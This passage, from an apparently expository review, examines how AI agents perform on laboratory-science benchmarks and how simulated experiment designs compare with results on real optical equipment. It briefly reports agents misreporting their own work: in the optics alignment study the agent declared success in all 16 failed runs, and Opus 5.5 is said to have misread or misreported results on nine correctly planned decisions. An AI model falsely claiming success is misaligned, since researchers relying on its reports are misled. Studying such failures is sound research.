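Opus 5.5 scored zero on 16 of the tasks that need experiments. In seven of those runs it accepted an explanation without testing it against an alternative, and in four it chose a procedure on weak early evidence. In one task, a sugar measurement on oyster tissue came out about 30 percent too low. Opus checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause, but never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which delivered only about 70 percent of the sample. More money would rarely have helped, because only 8 of its 21 failed runs had used at least 90 percent of their budget, and two of those eight succeeded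 when the budget was doubled.

The researchers also had Opus 5.5 write a plan before each run. During the run, Opus earned 87 percent of the available points on decisions that the plan stated in full and 62 percent on decisions that it left out. The agent worked out many of the missing decisions as results came in, so grading only the written plan would have underrated it. But Opus also lost points on 11 decisions that it had planned correctly, and in nine of those it ran the right experiment and then misread or misreported the result.

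### Scoring against what the laboratory decided

Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) used no simulator in *LabBench*. Their company, Gamow Labs, drew 20 decisions from records of real work in drug discovery and genomics. The agent gets the evidence that existed at the time and must commit to a next step. Graders apply 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent, which is a tie given the uncertainty of about 7 points either way. Grok 4.7 met 29.6 percent, Muse Spark 1.3 met 28.2 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18.4 percent. Of the 406 criteria, 182 were not met by any agent. The agents did best at identifying what a measurement represents (47 percent) and worst at choosing or ranking options (21 percent). None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

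To find out whether the models lacked knowledge, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had missed and added a one-sentence hint to each task. Astra then got all five right. The researchers conclude that the models know enough biology but do not reliably use it. The hints may have helped more than this conclusion allows for. In one task, a compound had set off a strong early signal in dying cells, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed that test but ranked it second. The hint was to rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander, which comes close to stating the answer.

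### Whether a different choice is a wrong one

Astra's score on that task rose from 4 to 15 out of 20 after the hint, so the score seems to depend heavily on the order of the experiments. The order would hardly have mattered if the laboratory could have run both experiments in the same week.

Another disagreement looks more like a real mistake. The laboratory had to choose how much enzyme to use, and for how long, to cut DNA into short fragments. All five agents chose the condition where the most common fragment length was 238 base pairs rather than 210. They ignored that condition's broad shoulder of fragments more than 1,000 base pairs long, a sign that much of the DNA was still uncut. The laboratory chose the condition without the shoulder. A biologist could defend the laboratory's choice from the trace of fragment lengths alone.

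Often the evidence is less clear, because the record contains the result of only one option. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) analyses this problem for a government that acts and an opposition that only advises. If both recommend what they think best, nobody can tell from the results whether following the opposition's advice would have turned out better. An agent that disagrees with a laboratory is in the opposition's position, because even if the laboratory's experiment succeeded, the agent's might have been better.

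Competent people also disagree with recorded decisions. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 248 cases in which a senior researcher had corrected an AI agent's plan for a computational project. Researchers new to the project saw both plans and chose the corrected one 73.4 percent of the time, while the best model did so 63.5 percent of the time. Models' answers varied on all of these cases, so the rates don't apply to research decisions in general. Still, if 73 percent is typical of people on such a test, a model's score should be compared with that figure rather than 100 percent.

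Expert review can remove some of the arbitrary choices. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks built from changes that scientists had made to published laboratory protocols. At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed each task, and the benchmark includes only those with high ratings for scientific accuracy. The best model, Claude Opus 5, got 59.2 percent of the points. The reviewers could judge whether a change made sense, but nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the score doesn't show whether the suggestions would have worked.

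The problem largely disappears when a laboratory has measured all the options. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) uses published studies that tested hundreds or thousands of candidates. In one task, the agent may measure 64 of 604 magnetic alloys, and each choice returns the recorded result for that alloy, whether or not an expert would have picked it. However, the agent cannot propose an alloy outside the list. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 72 percent of its trials and Opus 5.5 in 67 percent. One of the six tasks uses a model instead of recorded results.

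TwinLab-Bench falls between these approaches. Its hidden answers are mostly findings, such as the cause of a low reading, and an agent can reach them by more than one route. In successful runs, 36 percent of the agents' requests matched no step in the laboratory's own route. Many of these were extra controls that the agents had devised.

### Apparatus that nobody has measured

In TwinLab-Bench, an agent works within an existing laboratory but can use it in new ways. Each task lists the laboratory's procedures and the options for its equipment and reagents. Of the listed settings, 371 come from the record and 100 extend it. Of the decisive experiments on the laboratories' own routes, 78 percent use recorded conditions, 15 percent partly extend them and 7 percent fall outside them.

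A plan for a new apparatus would reverse those proportions. Suppose a laboratory has recorded the fringe contrast of its Michelson interferometer at ten differences in arm length. An estimate for an eleventh difference that lies between two of these would reflect the true spectrum of the ageing laser and the vibrations of the table, even though nobody had modelled them. If the plan calls for a different laser, the old contrast values no longer apply. If it adds a crystal and a second detector, the record contains no measurements of the quantity to be predicted. A calculator could still produce a number from the laws of optics, but that would be an ordinary simulation with only a few inputs taken from measurements.

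## Simulated results compared with real equipment

Researchers who build a new apparatus can compare its readings with the simulated ones. Physicists have done this for a few quantum optics experiments found by search programs. Other researchers have compared simulation with hardware for optical setups that an agent aligned and for a device whose settings came from a simulation. However, a laboratory that builds only its most promising designs learns little about the others.

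### Quantum experiments found by search programs

Physicists were building computer-designed experiments before language models could propose any. In 2016, Mario Krenn and colleagues in Vienna described MELVIN, a program that combines optical parts at random, calculates the quantum state that each arrangement would produce, and keeps those that meet a target. Vienna physicists built some of its designs. One successfully moved a photon cyclically through four states that differ in how its wavefront twists. Another, reported in 2018, successfully entangled three photons that each have three possible states instead of the usual two.

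PyTheus, which Krenn and others published in 2023, uses optimisation instead of random search. It represents an experiment as a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a path to a detector, and each line is a source that can send a pair of photons into two of the paths. Every line has a weight w, the amplitude for that source to emit. For four detectors a, b, c and d to fire together, two sources must emit, and there are three ways to divide four detectors into pairs. The total amplitude is

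A = w_ab w_cd + w_ac w_bd + w_ad w_bc

The terms add before squaring, so they can cancel, in which case the four detectors never fire together. PyTheus adjusts the weights until the calculated state matches the target, and removes as many lines as it can. The terms cancel only if nothing about the photons reveals which sources emitted them. This condition is built into the formula, but an experimenter has to achieve it by matching the photons' colour, timing and direction.

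One PyTheus design that has been tested in the laboratory concerns entanglement swapping. In the usual version, an experimenter starts with two entangled pairs of photons and jointly measures one photon from each pair, which leaves the other two entangled although they never interacted. *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents* (Arlt, Gu and Krenn, 2025) describes a newer operation that has the core properties of entanglement swapping but needs neither the entangled pairs nor the joint measurement. *Quanta* reported in 2025 that a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University had built the experiment and that it worked as intended.

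These experiments show that an idealised calculation can find unfamiliar layouts that work. They don't give a success rate, because people chose which designs were worth months of laboratory work. The 2023 paper on PyTheus alone presented 100 designs.

### What AI-Mandel's judge predicts

Arlt and colleagues have since used language models to choose the research question too. In their system, AI-Mandel, a "Researcher" agent reads the abstracts of three random quantum physics papers, along with two concepts that another program predicts will be fruitful together, and proposes an idea. A second agent checks whether the idea is new, and a third, the "Judge", checks whether it is feasible. Either can send the idea back with criticism. An "Expert" agent then writes instructions for PyTheus and corrects them if PyTheus returns an error. All the agents run on OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025.

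The Judge and the novelty checker approved 187 ideas. PyTheus ran successfully at least once for 184 of them before any person had looked at them. The researchers then reviewed those 184, selected seven as the most suitable for full research projects, and wrote two papers based on those seven.

The Judge's approval means PyTheus should be able to implement the idea, so the 98 percent success rate measures agreement between two pieces of software. A successful run can also leave an idea's main question unanswered. One of the seven ideas is to teleport a quantum state around a ring of stations so that it returns with a shifted phase. PyTheus ran it successfully, but Arlt and colleagues say they still don't know which resources would guarantee a shift.

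Another of the seven ideas shows that a correct state can leave out what is needed to produce it. The experiment swaps entanglement between two "logical" qubits, each of which spreads its information over four photons to protect it from errors. As the agent describes it, eight photons trigger detectors and eight more carry the result, so at least eight pairs must come from the same laser pulse.

A rough estimate shows how rarely this might happen. Suppose the laser fires 80 million times a second, each source emits a pair in 1 percent of pulses, and each photon has a 50 percent chance of reaching a working detector. The target state has eight terms, so suppose that eight different sets of sources can produce the right pattern. The expected rate is

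80,000,000 × 8 × 0.01⁸ × 0.5¹⁶ per second

or one success in more than 30,000 years. If each source emits in 5 percent of pulses, the wait falls to about a month, but brighter sources also emit more surplus pairs, some of which look like successes. The researchers call the proposal "immediately actionable". Their follow-up paper starts with simpler systems, which should be much easier to build.

### Aligning optics on the bench and in simulation

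*Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (Lopez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) makes a more systematic comparison. Language models that can interpret images aligned three optical systems, first on a real table and then in simulations made to match. People had designed and set up the systems, so the agents only had to operate them.

The first system was a Michelson interferometer, in which the agent had to bring two beams together at the centre of a camera image. The second was a two-mirror cavity, in which the agent had to land a faint beam on a bright one that hid it. The third was a relay of four mirrors, in which no light reached the camera at the end until every mirror pointed roughly the right way. At each step, the agent received one image and either turned mirrors or, in the relay, could have a robot arm move the camera using methods developed for OptoMate.

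For each system, the researchers chose ten random starting misalignments and gave the same ten to every model. These are the laboratory results:

| Model | Interferometer, mean final error | Cavity, runs aligned | Relay, runs aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75 pixels | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 161 pixels | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 182 pixels | not tested | not tested |
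| Qwen3-VL-32B | not tested | 0 of 10 | not tested |

The interferometer error is the sum of both beams' distances from the centre of an image 1,920 pixels wide. The agent declared success in all 16 failed runs on the cavity and relay.

The researchers then ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulations. They describe the gap between simulation and laboratory as "relatively small" and plot error against the number of steps, but they give no figure for the size of the gap. On all three systems, the agent progressed at about the same pace in simulation as in the laboratory.

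The simulated and real results matched closely partly because the simulators already contained measurements of the equipment. For the interferometer, the researchers set the beams' widths and their response to the motors to match those in the laboratory. For the cavity, they cut the two beams out of real camera images and moved the faint one according to the measured motor response. Only the relay simulator started from the planned layout, tracing rays between mirrors in their nominal positions.

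The agents also corrected their errors as they went. Suppose a beam is 1,000 pixels from its target and every correction moves it 20 percent less than expected. A single correction leaves it 200 pixels away. An agent that looks again and repeats the correction gets to 40 pixels and then to 8. An inaccurate simulator can therefore predict the final result quite well, as long as the real agent can see where the beam is. The agents could compensate in the same way for motor slip, slack in the screws and small errors in camera placement, all of which affected the real equipment.

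The comparison may understate the gap. For the relay, it includes only the nine starting positions from which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in the laboratory. In the tenth, the agent mistook a diffuse red speckle for the beam, and nobody tested whether it would make the same mistake in simulation. For the interferometer, the researchers calculated the final error from the commanded motor positions, using an earlier calibration, so the result would not directly reflect a motor slip. They also inspected the final images and confirmed that the beams overlapped.

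Getting beams to overlap is also easier than producing a working interferometer. The final image from a typical run still contains stripes, which a single wide detector might average out.

These results support using a fitted simulator to develop agents for existing equipment, but a new experiment plan has no camera images or motor calibration to fit the simulator to.

### An optical network that failed on the device

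Oguz, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *In Situ Training of Optical Neural Networks by Coding Agents*, started from settings calculated with an ideal model of their optical neural network, a device that performs a calculation with light. The device classifies handwritten digits as 0, 1 or 2. Laser light reflects back and forth between a mirror and a spatial light modulator, a screen whose pixels each delay the light by an adjustable amount. One region of the screen displays the digit, and two others display patterns called phase masks, which redirect the light. Each of the three possible answers has its own area on a camera, and the device's answer is the one whose area receives the most light.

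The two masks together have nearly 380,000 pixels. The researchers first set the pixels using the ideal model, which assumed that everything was in its planned position. The masks classified 98 percent of test digits correctly in simulation but only 35 percent on the device, about the same as guessing.

The regions of the screen were several pixels from their planned positions, and the beam was slightly astigmatic, meaning it focused differently in two directions. Oguz and colleagues think these deviations probably caused the failure. Pixels on this kind of screen are about 9 micrometres wide, so the offsets were probably less than a tenth of a millimetre, much smaller than the placement errors of OptoMate's robot arm.

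The researchers then tried several ways to recover the accuracy on the device:

| How the masks were set | Test accuracy on the device |
| --- | --- |
| Ideal model | 35% |
| Trial and error by standard learning algorithms | at most 52.5% |
| Agent with only the task description | 91.1% |
| Agent with notes or lessons from earlier sessions, three runs | 89.2%, 91.3%, 96.8% |
| Model fitted to about 67,000 camera images | 96.3% |

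The agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5, could display any pattern and see the resulting camera image, for up to 51,200 measurements. The instructions forbade them to simulate the light, so they had to learn about the device by testing it. They displayed a disc on each region of the screen to find where it appeared on the camera, and tilted the light at each region to see how far it moved. They used 48 such measurements to work out the magnifications, astigmatism and sensitivity to tilt, and the results agreed with the fitted model.

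Some agents corrected the original masks with a few adjustments, such as shifts and lenses, while others started again. The agent that had only the task description noticed that a lens on the first mask produced a pattern that differed between digits. It divided the mask into four sections, gave each its own lens and prism, and tuned them on the device. Both methods replaced hundreds of thousands of unknown pixel values with a few quantities that an agent could measure.

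The best agent run and the fitted model differed by half a percentage point, which is within the statistical uncertainty. That run also benefited from an earlier session, which had used its own measurements. On a second task, compressing images of clothing, the fitted model remained ahead.

The fitted model calculates the spread of light by the same method as the ideal one, but the researchers had adjusted it to match measurements of the device. Its success suggests that the ideal model failed mostly because its input values were wrong, and less because of model discrepancy, the error that remains even with the right values. Running the ideal model with its planes shifted by a few pixels would probably have shown how fragile the masks were, but someone would still have had to measure the actual shifts.

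The alignment agents and the network agents both succeeded by measuring and correcting. The original masks had to work without correction, and an experiment plan that relied entirely on simulated settings would have to as well.

### Google's laboratory work

A plan can also reach the laboratory without a physics simulation. In August 2026, Google researchers reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think had adapted growth recipes to the constraints of a particular laboratory. Experimenters used the recipes to grow single layers of three semiconductors, molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide, on the first attempt. Laboratories have published many ways to grow these materials, so the model had good examples to start from. First-attempt success is still useful evidence, because nobody could fix the recipe after a failure.

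The team also used Google's Co-Scientist system to design a safer way to make an MXene, one of a family of layered compounds of metal and carbon or nitrogen. The reactor produced a layered material that resembled the target, but the researchers have not confirmed its atomic structure. Without further measurements, they cannot tell whether they made that MXene.

In biological laboratory work that Google reported in October 2026, checks before each run caught handling errors, but only a control experiment exposed a false lead. A check made before a run can't show whether an effect seen later has the expected cause. Experimenters can test that with a control, in which they remove the supposed cause and see whether the effect remains.

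### Improvements that nobody has built yet

Agents have reported large gains in virtual optics laboratories. In *QuOptLab*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated laboratory with a robot arm and had it improve two experiments over several rounds.

The first experiment measures the thickness of transparent films around 500 nanometres thick. A film delays the light passing through it, which shifts the fringes in an interferometer. In the best of three runs under normal conditions, the agent reduced the mean squared error on unseen samples from 7.13 to 0.066 square nanometres, so the typical error fell from about 2.7 to 0.26 nanometres. The best runs with heavy light loss and with strong background light improved less, to typical errors of about 1.4 and 0.65 nanometres respectively.

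Most of the gain in the best run came when the agent switched from comparing the phase of the fringes on and off the film to measuring the strength of the fringes near the film's edge. The second method works if real edges affect the light as the simulated ones do. A real film's edge may be ragged or thin out gradually, and the method could then lose much of its advantage.

In the second experiment, the agent redesigned a coupler that passes light from a chip to an optical fibre, and raised its simulated efficiency from 85.81 to 91.98 percent. The final change increased the height of a polymer layer from 2.8 to 2.9 micrometres, so part of the gain may depend on how precisely a manufacturer can control that height.

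Li and colleagues caution that the improvements depend on the assumptions of their virtual laboratory and its optical models, and that nobody has yet established whether the improvements carry over to a physical laboratory. They plan to manufacture and test the most promising couplers, and they say the virtual laboratory's physics needs more systematic verification.

Language models have rarely been used with real equipment in nanophotonics, which controls light with structures smaller than its wavelength. *A Comprehensive Review of Large Language Models for Nanophotonics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has tables listing 18 works that use a general-purpose language model, and only one of them involved hardware. In that work, an agent operated existing surfaces that steer microwaves, and carried out 90.2 percent of simple commands and 72.3 percent of complex ones. The tables don't list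 a newly designed device that was made and measured for any of the 18 works.

The same tables list 28 works that use more specialised neural networks, and nine of those include measurements or fabricated devices. Part of the difference may arise because the first language-model studies in the field appeared in 2024 and fabricating devices takes time.

One of the nine gives both simulated and measured values. Marzban and colleagues (2025) designed a surface that deflects red, green and blue light by the same angle. In simulation, the surface sent 24.7 percent of the light in the right direction for the worst of the three colours. The measured values were between 17.7 and 22.1 percent, all below the lowest simulated value.

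The device worked, but its worst colour was 7 percentage points less efficient when measured than in simulation. That loss is larger than the new method's simulated advantage of 5.9 points over a conventional design method, which reached 18.8 percent. The conventional design would probably have lost some efficiency too, but we can't tell whether the new method would still be better without building both.

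A model trained on measurements can do much better. In another of the nine works, a network trained on about 25,000 measured spectra from patterned silver surfaces made predictions that agreed with experiments to 99.79 percent. Its training data came from the same kind of surface it was predicting, much as with the fitted model of the optical network.

### Which designs get built

Laboratories choose the designs that look most promising and tend to publish the ones that work. Both choices make simulation look more reliable than it is. Suppose a group of laboratories builds 20 approved designs, and 44 percent of such designs work, as in the earlier false-pass calculation. On average, about nine would work and eleven would fail. If the laboratories publish every success but only one failure in five, about 80 percent of the published designs will have worked.

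About 11 percent of the protein designs that OpenAI tested in November 2026 bound their targets, according to UA.News. The rest failed even though specialised biology models had helped to choose the candidates.

To measure how well a check works, researchers would need to build plans that it rejected as well as plans that it approved. If they built only approved plans, they could find out how many of those fail, but not how many bad plans the check had caught. With both groups, the share of bad plans that pass is

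share = a × f_a / (a × f_a + r × f_r)

where a and r are the shares of all plans that the check approves and rejects, and f_a and f_r are the shares of each group that fail when built. Suppose the check approves 40 percent of plans, and researchers build 30 approved and 30 rejected ones at random. If 15 of the approved plans and 27 of the rejected ones fail, then 27 percent of bad plans pass the check. Samples of this size would leave a lot of uncertainty. The failure rate among approved plans, for example, could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

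None of the hardware studies described here built such a sample of experiment plans. Arlt and colleagues did part of this in software by sending PyTheus ideas that AI-Mandel's reviewers had rejected as well as the approved ones. This tests whether the reviewers can predict what PyTheus will run, but it doesn't show which designs would work on an optical table.

The optical neural network came closer, because trying a new design only requires displaying different masks, and a measurement takes about a tenth of a second. Oguz and colleagues scored a range of the agents' designs on both the fitted model and the device. The two sets of accuracies had a correlation of 0.88, so the model accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation between designs. The model is good enough to separate strong designs from weak ones, but it could misjudge which of two similar designs is better. The figure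 applies to one device and a model fitted to it, but researchers could run the same test on other programmable equipment without building each design from new parts.
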